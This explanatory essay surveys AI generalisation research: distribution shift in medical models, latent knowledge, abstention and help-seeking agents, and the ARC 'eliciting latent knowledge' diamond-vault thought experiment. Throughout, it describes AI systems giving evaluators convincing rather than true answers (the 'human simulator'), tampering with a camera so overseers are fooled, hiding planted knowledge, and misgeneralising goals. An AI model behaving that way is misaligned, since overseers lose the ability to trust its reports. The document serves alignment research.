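# Correct versus merely safe generalisation: getting true answers from AI on questions humans cannot check

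## Safe answers, correct answers and questions nobody can check

Generalisation, in machine learning, is how a model behaves on inputs it never met in training. AI safety researchers distinguish two goals for it. Safe generalisation means avoiding catastrophic or irreversible harm on new inputs, whether or not the answers are right. Correct generalisation means giving answers on new inputs that are true, or at least as accurate as the model's knowledge allows. A system can generalise safely without generalising correctly, and for many purposes that is good enough. It is not enough when people want advice on an uncheckable question, because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A question is uncheckable if the available human evaluators cannot reliably verify its answer, even with time and tools.

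### Training and distribution shift

Take a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its training data consist of labelled examples, each pairing a patient's readings x with a doctor's verdict y, sepsis or no sepsis. The model itself is a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters θ. Training feeds in an example, measures with a loss function L how far the output lies from the label, and nudges the parameters in whatever direction shrinks the loss. After many repetitions the parameters come close to minimising the average loss over all n examples:

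$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

That sum does not include other patients. Many functions fit the same examples about equally well but disagree elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it later meets. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical case in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. A sepsis model performs very well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. Investigators try importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for differences in the input data, but it barely helps. They then find that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different numbers for the same patient, so the measurements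 need to be recalibrated.

Machine-learning researchers commonly sort such shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs and outcomes changes. Butler and colleagues set out this scheme but find it incomplete, because it does not identify what caused the change. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, as when older patients start arriving but a given set of readings still implies the same risk. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, as when a revised treatment protocol changes what the readings imply. Disease rates can also change while symptoms stay the same, and new equipment can make an unchanged disease look different, as happened with the sepsis model. In healthcare, several of these shifts usually happen together. According to *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), a model with expert-level benchmark scores might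 miss a third of malignant lesions in a new clinic only because the lighting differs.

In the sepsis story, somebody noticed the problem because the predictions clashed with what doctors expected. Noticing it required a second source of truth, which we don't have for questions nobody can check.

### Four outcomes, and silence

Suppose the second hospital has an adviser model that diagnoses and also recommends treatment. A feverish, confused patient arrives at night, and the patient does have sepsis. A nurse consults the model.

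| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The model identifies sepsis and the bacterium behind it, and recommends a suitable antibiotic. The patient recovers. | The model names the wrong bacterium, but the broad antibiotic it recommends kills the real one too. The patient recovers. |
| **Unsafe** | The model identifies sepsis and, through its link to the drug pump, starts a drug to which the patient is allergic before anyone can object. | The model classifies the readings as normal and recommends sending the patient home. |

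The two cells on the left differ only in what the model did with a true diagnosis, so accuracy alone does not guarantee safety. The problem in the top right cell is easier to overlook because the wrong diagnosis did no harm that night. But a hospital that relied on such diagnoses to track which bacteria were spreading would get a false picture, and no bad outcome on the ward would reveal the error.

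Researchers have looked for cases in the bottom right cell by giving models false medical evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), the evidence often misled the models instead of triggering their safety mechanisms. An automated judge found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 outputs, even though some of the queries were potentially hazardous.

The table omits one possible reply, which is that the model cannot tell and the nurse should call a doctor. This reply is neither a correct nor an incorrect diagnosis, because it makes no claim about the patient, and it is safe when a doctor is nearby. In what researchers call a low-stakes setting, where no single mistake does lasting damage, a hospital might tolerate non-answers and wrong answers equally. But a non-answer prompts the nurse to look elsewhere, whereas a confident wrong diagnosis gives her a reason to stop looking.

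Medical benchmarks differ in how they score refusals to answer. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese licensing examinations, marks every refusal as incorrect, on the grounds that an examination measures correct answers. When its testers removed the images from some questions, models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer with a note that the figure was missing. That was arguably the best available response, but it received the same score as a misdiagnosis. The scoring in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) is more useful for distinguishing the two, because its testers delete the right option, or the information needed to find it, and count correct abstentions separately from confident wrong answers.

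Vague answers can also pass for cautious ones. *MedPRESS* (2026) measures how models respond when a patient presses them to endorse an unsafe belief. About a fifth of the answer labels (20.3%) were "ambiguous", mostly because the answer was noncommittal or did not clearly reject the belief. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a fairly low rate of unsafe agreement, 34.7%, but was ambiguous 36.3% of the time. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed least often, at 21.9%, and was ambiguous only 3.5% of the time. A noncommittal answer can be unsafe because a patient who hears nothing against stopping a medicine may well stop it.

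### Hard to answer, hard to check

Sepsis is hard to diagnose at first, but the diagnosis is easier to check a few days later, when laboratory results are in and doctors have seen how the illness developed. The difficulty of finding an answer is separate from the difficulty of verifying it, and mathematics now provides an extreme example.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line in the complex plane, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of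 the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it consists of about 17 million lines of code and no human-readable paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody could referee that by reading it, but the code is in Lean, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that verifies proofs once someone has rewritten them in its language. Lean removes a bottleneck described in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), which is that no researcher can personally verify every result. The check is reliable because a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so the check doesn't depend on the author's honesty or competence.

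The Lean community certified the proof within a day. According to Torres, its checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before. He had asked whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether Lean accepts the code without errors, whether the code proves that theorem, and whether the proof depends on a flaw in the kernel. Only the first question requires human judgement about meaning, and it concerns the statement, not the 17 million lines beneath it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's verdict of "full confidence". The checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. A 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by a human for humans, was less certain than the Lean proof. Another mathematician posted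 it on the same day, and within hours readers using AI models were reporting problems in it.

A forecast cannot be checked when it is made. "Will this patient be alive in ten years?" has a definite answer, but it arrives too late for the doctor who must choose a treatment now, and too late to serve as a training label for the model advising that doctor. It is even harder to check whether a patient who died would have lived on a different antibiotic, because no later event settles it. Judgements about research fall somewhere between these cases. Experts can argue at length about which of two research programmes deserves ten years of funding, but nobody learns what the unfunded programme would have found. Some questions are easy to answer even though the answers can't be checked. For example, a person can easily report what they are thinking about, but nobody else can confirm it.

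### Knowledge a model does not report

An answer that nobody can check might be wrong because the model lacks the information, or because it has the information but outputs something else. Latent knowledge is information that a model has but does not necessarily report. Here, "has" means only that the information is present in the numbers the model computes between input and output, and that it affects the model's behaviour.

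In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write replies that fit a female user but to deny, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. Because they planted this secret themselves, the result shows only that a gap between what a model knows and what it says can exist. *Inside-Out* (2025) covers ordinary facts that nobody had trained the models to conceal. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its visible outputs. In all three language models tested, the internal scores were more accurate, by an average relative gap of 40%.

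Elicitation is any method that gets a model to report or use what it already knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the central difficulty as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the problem in 2020 by dividing information into accessible and inaccessible. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things people can check also reports it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. The answer to "Am I coughing?" is accessible, but the answer to "What is happening with my immune system?" may not be. People can't always tell when the second condition is met. For example, a model trained on next-day predictions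 may also forecast a year ahead correctly, but nobody can tell whether it has until the year is over.

Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, explains the idea with a civilisation that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Its astronomers record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a model that predicts them accurately far into the future. They also want to know why the planets move as they do. They could train the model to output an explanation with each prediction, but they would need a way to score the explanations, and they don't know the law of gravity to check them against. The best they can do is reward accurate predictions together with succinct, plausible explanations, and many plausible explanations are false.

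Christiano called the behaviour that such training may produce the instrumental policy. For a loss L(x, y) that scores output y on input x, it is

$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_{y} L(x, y)$$

which in words means "give whatever answer scores best". On questions people can check, this coincides with telling the truth. On the others it amounts to giving whatever the evaluators find most convincing, and the loss contains nothing that would penalise the switch. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives two reasons why training might even favour it. The policy is short to specify, whereas an honest reporter needs extra machinery to translate the model's internal account into human terms. And the truth can look odd. If Bob refuses ice cream every third day and today is cold, "because it is cold" is the more convincing explanation of his refusal and the wrong one.

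In the story, Flint assumes that a model which predicts the planets well has in some sense discovered Newton's laws. A commenter objected at the time that people had predicted motions in the sky since antiquity without knowing those laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in unseen ones with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and did not depend on distance. The same search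 recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the first team had encoded positions. They also found that with a window of 100 past positions, their model came to encode the geometry of ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton, while with a window of only two it encoded forces almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). The model with the long window made better predictions, so astronomers who chose the best predictor would have kept that one. No elicitation method could have drawn a clean law from it, because it did not contain one. Even the model that encoded forces did not output an equation. Liu and colleagues found the forces with linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to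 the model's internal activations. They point out that probing requires knowing beforehand what to look for, which Flint's astronomers would not have known.

Christiano argued that if some AI systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with human interests, people will need AI that competes equally well on their behalf. A system whose goal is easy to measure can use everything it has worked out, including what it could never be trained to explain. People who can ask only accessible questions must choose between plans using proxy measures. He compared them to a company that decides everything by A/B tests on easily measured quantities and so runs down its code, its goodwill and whatever else it cannot measure. People are at a disadvantage because human flourishing in particular would have to be accessible, whereas a dangerous system could have any accessible goal that rewards gaining influence.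 If this argument is right, merely safe answers are not enough, because people with harmless but mistaken AI advisers would lose out to harmful systems that act on correct answers. The argument assumes that hidden information is a real advantage and that someone builds the rival systems. It would also be weaker if human interests had good measurable proxies, though Christiano doubted that they would in the long run.

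Flint accepted the diagnosis. Machine learning defines a space of possible programs, scores them and searches for a high scorer. Flint took Christiano's argument as a general case against relying on this method, because the scoring fails exactly where honesty is at issue. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves with a reason for each part, and Flint thought AI could take more from that tradition. Christiano replied in the comments that search was working far better than design in AI, and that he saw his job as preparing for that to continue. He was more hopeful about design if AI systems themselves became the designers. Another commenter argued that even a system whose builders understand every part becomes opaque again once it has read a book, because what it learned came from search.

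The planetary experiments bear on this dispute too. The choice of a two-step window changed what the search found. But Liu and colleagues chose two steps because they already knew the answer was Newton's equation, which is second-order, so two successive positions are enough to determine the next.

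## Agents that retrain, abstain or ask for help

People can sometimes keep an AI system safe on unfamiliar inputs without finding out what it knows. They can correct its mistakes before the damage adds up, let it decline to answer, or have it hand the decision to someone else. Researchers have bounded how much can go wrong under each approach, but none of these bounds guarantees correct answers unless someone can already supply or at least score them.

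### Retraining when no single decision matters much

In 2021 Christiano proposed studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, in what he called the low-stakes setting. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Distribution shift, a change in the inputs the system receives, is then much less of a threat. The system may do badly for a while, but its developers keep training it on the new inputs and it adapts before the losses become large.

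Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility, a measure of how well things go overall, if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. The largest difference that a single decision can make to this utility is ρ. The retraining delay is k, which means that developers have time to train on everything up to step t before the system decides at step t + k. The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most

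$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

where the O hides a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, take ρ = 1 and k = 10. Over 10,000 decisions the permitted loss is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 1,000,000 decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions. If one decision could cost 10,000 instead of 1, the same formula would permit a loss of 10 million in the shorter run, and the bound would be worthless.

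The derivation uses a convenient feature of U_t. Because it already supposes aligned behaviour after step t, an aligned output at the next step adds no further loss, so U_{t+1}(y\*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t), where the star marks an aligned model's output. The total shortfall therefore splits into one-step shortfalls:

$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

Each term compares two outputs in the same situation, which the theory of online learning (learning while acting) can handle. If the loss function is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), the standard training method keeps this sum to the order of √T. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and for them Christiano offered only a heuristic argument that whatever training fails to find will handicap both the aligned and the unaligned model.

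All this assumes that developers can compute U_t. Christiano said they can't, since the best decision may depend on facts on which developers get no feedback for years. He made the assumption anyway to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing sudden disasters, so the bound doesn't help where nobody can score the answers.

Suppose developers train on human ratings instead, and the raters prefer a wrong answer on one question in twenty, with the full loss of 1 each time. Retraining moves the system towards the answers raters prefer, so these errors remain while the ratings look excellent. Over a million decisions the errors add up to a loss of 50,000, five times the permitted loss, and further retraining never brings the average below 0.05 per decision.

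One reader who later returned to the proposal thought existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem, and that the remaining danger was abrupt, irreversible change. That may be right when ratings track the truth, but Christiano was worried about when they don't. He thought that even if every big change took thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people understood none of the steps.

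### Declining to answer

An adviser model that can reply "I can't tell" makes fewer mistakes, but one that always replies this way is useless. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way to limit both problems however strange the inputs. Their learner receives labelled examples from a distribution P and then meets inputs from any other distribution Q. It produces an ordinary classifier h together with a set S of inputs that it will classify, and it abstains on everything outside S. Writing f for the true labelling, the quantities to keep small are

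$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x) \text{ and } x\in S], \qquad \text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]$$

The second quantity limits abstention on familiar inputs only. Nobody could promise a low rate on Q, because sometimes most of Q deserves rejection.

Given n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, their algorithm guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that err_Q ≤ 2ε and rej_P ≤ ε, where

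$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of candidate classifiers is. With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million examples of each kind, the learner is guaranteed to misclassify at most 6.8% of the new inputs and abstain on at most 3.4% of the old ones. With only 10,000 examples of each kind, the error bound is 57%, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A large neural network has a far higher d. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, no learner can improve much on this dependence on d and n.

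The algorithm first trains a classifier h, then searches for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. The true labelling f is in the class and agrees with h on the training data, so if h still made many errors on the inputs it accepts, f would be such a classifier and the search would not have stopped.

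This requires a batch of the new inputs in advance. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 might not flag any single COVID scan as unusual, but a dense cluster of similar new scans is suspicious as a group. In a small experiment on handwriting, a variant of the method trained on lower-case letters kept its accuracy high on a mixture of upper- and lower-case letters, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

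The proof also assumes that f belongs to the class and stays the same between training and use, so it doesn't cover concept shift. Abstentions can also be unfairly distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method for a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people, and would instead collect more varied data or not use machine learning.

Let P be the distribution of questions with reliable labels and Q the distribution of uncheckable ones. The abstention rate on Q is at most rej_P, the abstention rate on P, plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If P and Q don't overlap, a system can satisfy the guarantee by declining every uncheckable question.

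An honest answerer and Christiano's instrumental policy agree on everything people can check. If the class contains both, the algorithm must abstain on nearly all the questions where they differ. Abstaining is a safe response to a real ambiguity, but it leaves those questions unanswered.

### The case for caution

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a research agenda around this kind of behaviour. His *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* starts from the observation that developers would be unlikely to release a system that did harmful things in training. If a system does such things after release, the cause is probably some difference between the training and deployment environments. Exceptions include rare faults that testing missed and harm caused jointly by several agents that are each safe alone.

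Plaut grants that more varied training helps, but it can't cover situations that did not exist when training ended. Developers also can't train a system to generalise correctly every time. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, then one day find a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Developers could add vases to the training data, but there will always be another object they didn't think of. Plaut concludes that nobody can design or learn, in advance, a reward function that is right for every situation.

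A large language model could infer more than the example suggests, because its training text contains plenty about vases. The argument still holds wherever the data don't settle the question. A better training method can't recover missing information, so someone has to supply it after deployment.

Constant human supervision would help, but there would soon be too many systems for people to watch, and people are too slow to approve every action. AI supervisors might also misgeneralise. Plaut therefore wants agents to detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and do something harmless until help arrives. One person could then supervise many agents.

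Plaut accepts the objection that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty, and intends the method as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to catch one that isn't. The idea is that an agent uncertain about its own objective has a reason to ask for help. Plaut also studies caution without outside help, because he expects commercial pressure to lead to agents being used without enough supervisors.

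### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent whose mistakes may be irreparable. At each of T steps it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability that action y on input x avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

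$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

An agent's chance of surviving a series of steps is the product of its chances of surviving each one, so small risks matter much more than in the low-stakes setting, where errors are averaged. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero too. The agent never observes μ_t, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. What makes learning possible is an assumption they call local generalisation. If π is the mentor's policy, there is a constant L such that

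$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

In words, what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do in this one.

That is not enough by itself. In the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has a regret approaching 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many sections and lets the safe action vary independently between them. The agent passes through most sections without asking for help there, so it has to guess. It guesses wrong a fixed fraction of the time, and the small risks accumulate.

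The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, such as one with finite VC dimension, and the inputs aren't too tightly clustered. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, so it makes few mistakes. It asks for help when an input is too far from the relevant inputs it has already asked about, which limits the harm from each mistake. With n-dimensional inputs, its regret then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)).

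An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that is never reset and where some actions cannot be undone. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent that learns only by trying cannot tell which is which before it chooses.

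With a mentor, both the lost reward and the number of requests grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T but can be only slightly slower. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, an agent asks for help on about 3% of steps if its inputs are one-dimensional and about 53% if they are ten-dimensional. The method also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliarity, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

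### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Real detectors are far from perfect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested several in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned to reach the wall instead of the coin, because in training doing one had always meant doing the other. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

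The team let the agent request moves from a second agent, trained on levels where the coin was in a different place, and ran the experiments on 1,000 levels. Help raised the score even when the agent rarely asked. But if it asked whenever its action probabilities looked uncertain, most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Using anomaly detectors to decide when to ask worked better, but no better than asking at random.

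To see what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one that received the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal state, and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The most likely explanation is that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, no detector that reads only that state could detect that the coin had moved.

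In a follow-up that Plaut describes, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. One of the two best rules was to ask with a small fixed probability at every step, so that an agent that keeps failing eventually gets help. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the agent would ask too late.

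Slightly more varied training also fixed the problem, without the agent having to ask for help. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins across the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level. Correct generalisation is better than a request for help, but the experimenters knew in advance which feature to vary.

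Results from language models are somewhat more encouraging. Plaut and collaborators tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The probability a model gave its chosen answer helped to predict whether the answer was right, and did so better in more capable models. Chat models were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% were not right 90% of the time, but their probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right. The questions all had known answers, so the study does not show whether this holds for questions humans cannot check.

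Another experiment tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which they used software tools. The testers told the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Safety scores, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.40 on average, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The added caution came from the prompt, not from training to refuse dangerous actions, and Plaut notes that any prompt about safety might have had some of the same effect.

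### A mentor who does not know

In CoinRun the mentor had trained on the test levels and so had learned where the coin might be. Suppose instead that a hospital's adviser model is given a case of an unusual infection and asks a senior doctor, who sincerely recommends the less effective of two harmless drugs. The model then recommends the same drug, so its regret, which measures the gap between agent and mentor, is zero. After a few such cases it will recommend that drug to similar patients without asking. Nothing in the method would correct the error, because the model never observes payoffs.

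The theorems allow the mentor to be suboptimal and guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. That can be enough for safety, because a doctor who can't identify an infection may still know that it is safe to wait for the laboratory. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. But on a question humans cannot check, even a very careful mentor may not know which answer is true, and then the agent won't know either.

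An agent can outdo its mentor under other assumptions. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy shows that an agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result covers finitely many situations and hypotheses about the world. It would help only if the mentor sometimes gives the true answer.

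Sarah Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor in 2026. As Plaut summarises the work, their agent has a policy that performs well in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of zero. It tries the policy where conditions are close to those of training, and stops using it in regions where the results are bad. In longer runs, it can explore further from familiar conditions. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards don't drop too suddenly between similar situations, its average reward approaches that of the best possible choices, and isn't limited by what a mentor knows. But the agent learns from the reward it sees each time it acts, and there is no reliable reward for answering a question humans cannot check.

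## The vault thought experiment and two reporters that training cannot tell apart

People can reward a model for a task they can check, such as predicting what a camera will show, and a model that does this well may work out the true answers to questions they cannot check. They then need to get the model to report those answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation. They argued that the obvious way to train a model to answer honestly could instead produce one that tells people what they would have believed anyway.

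### The diamond and the camera

In the thought experiment, a diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and moving machinery. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI system runs it while they watch through a camera.

The system's core is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. The owners rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the best rating.

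Most of the sequences are too intricate for a person to follow, so the owners judge by the video alone. The search might find a plan that keeps the thief out. It might also find one that looks the same on video because a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of the diamond while the thief takes the real one.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them because a system that searches harder may find ways around those too. It would also be odd for the owners to add sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

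A good predictor need not contain every fact behind what it predicts, as the planetary models described earlier showed, but it must take the screen into account to predict what the camera will record after the screen goes up. Its computation therefore contains information that distinguishes this plan from one in which the diamond stays put. ARC proposes adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter used that information to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

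ARC set a fairly low standard for such a reporter. It covers only plain questions whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong, the model understands the question, and the model has the information needed to answer it correctly.

### Same score, different answers

The owners can't label the cases that would fool them, so they can start by letting a weak AI run the vault, one whose plans they can follow and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They label these scenarios, train the reporter to match the labels, and hope it keeps answering correctly when the stronger AI takes over.

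To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owners each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A reasoner can use the net to infer the variables it can't see from those it can. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The owners' net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

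A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's net and looks up which of the owners' categories contains that point. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the two reporters answer as follows.

| Scenario | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
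|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a screen that shows a picture of it | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporters only on the first two rows, where they have the same loss, so its inductive bias determines which one it produces. Nobody has shown that this bias favours the truthful reporter.

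Christiano had described the same choice before the report, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined an AI that makes money for him and also answers questions, but is trained only on questions that people can answer reliably. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants it to tell him about the merger and the executives' talks from which it inferred the merger. He called this honest reporting the intended policy. The alternative is the instrumental policy from his earlier essay, which gives whatever answer scores best. When the score measures agreement with human labels, the instrumental policy is a human simulator. Changing the scoring rule does not by itself remove the problem, because the instrumental policy would then give whatever answers score best under the new rule.

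Christiano saw two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. This policy can score better than an honest one when the labels contain predictable mistakes, and an AI that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions.

The "optimism about generalization" in Christiano's title is a view he had often met among machine-learning researchers. Many who were hopeful about alignment expected that, with a suitable training strategy, sufficiently capable models would report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the score. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano's main disagreement with the sceptics was about method. He wanted to find the simplest case in which the strategy fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

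### A thousand labels, ten mistakes

The two reporters tie only if the labels are perfect. Suppose the owners label 1,000 scenarios and get 10 wrong because a reflection in the glass makes an empty pedestal look occupied. The human simulator predicts that the reflection will fool people, so it matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator reports that the pedestal is empty in those 10 scenarios, so it matches only 990. Training to match the labels now favours the human simulator, because the direct translator's 10 true answers count as errors.

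This happens because the mistakes are predictable. If the owners had pressed the wrong key ten times at random, the human simulator couldn't have predicted those errors, and both reporters would have failed to match about ten labels.

A bias towards simple models can outweigh a few predictable mistakes, but not a steady rate of them. As an idealisation, suppose that training selects the reporter that gives the shortest total description of the labels, counting the bits needed to specify the reporter and the bits needed to list its exceptions. Listing which 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels differ from the direct translator's answers takes about

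$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} \approx 78 \text{ bits}$$

The direct translator still wins if its own description is more than 78 bits shorter than the human simulator's, which is a tiny difference for a neural network. With a million labels and the same 1% error rate, the list takes about 81,000 bits, while the reporters stay the same length. So collecting more labels of the same quality makes the wrong reporter more likely to win.

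Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of each argument. If an agent observes o and is asked about a variable Y, they call its answer y honest when

$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities, so an honest answer is the agent's best guess, which may be false. An "evaluation simulator" gives the evaluator's best guess instead. The theorems concern agents that act optimally under every change to their environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator.

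The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only certainty, and only for methods that have no preference among equally capable agents. Real training methods do favour some agents over others, and the theorem doesn't establish which ones. The first result assumes perfect optimisation, but real networks don't fit every quirk in their labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews evidence that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its mistakes and copy others. It suggests that models are most likely to copy a mistake when a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", explains many labels.

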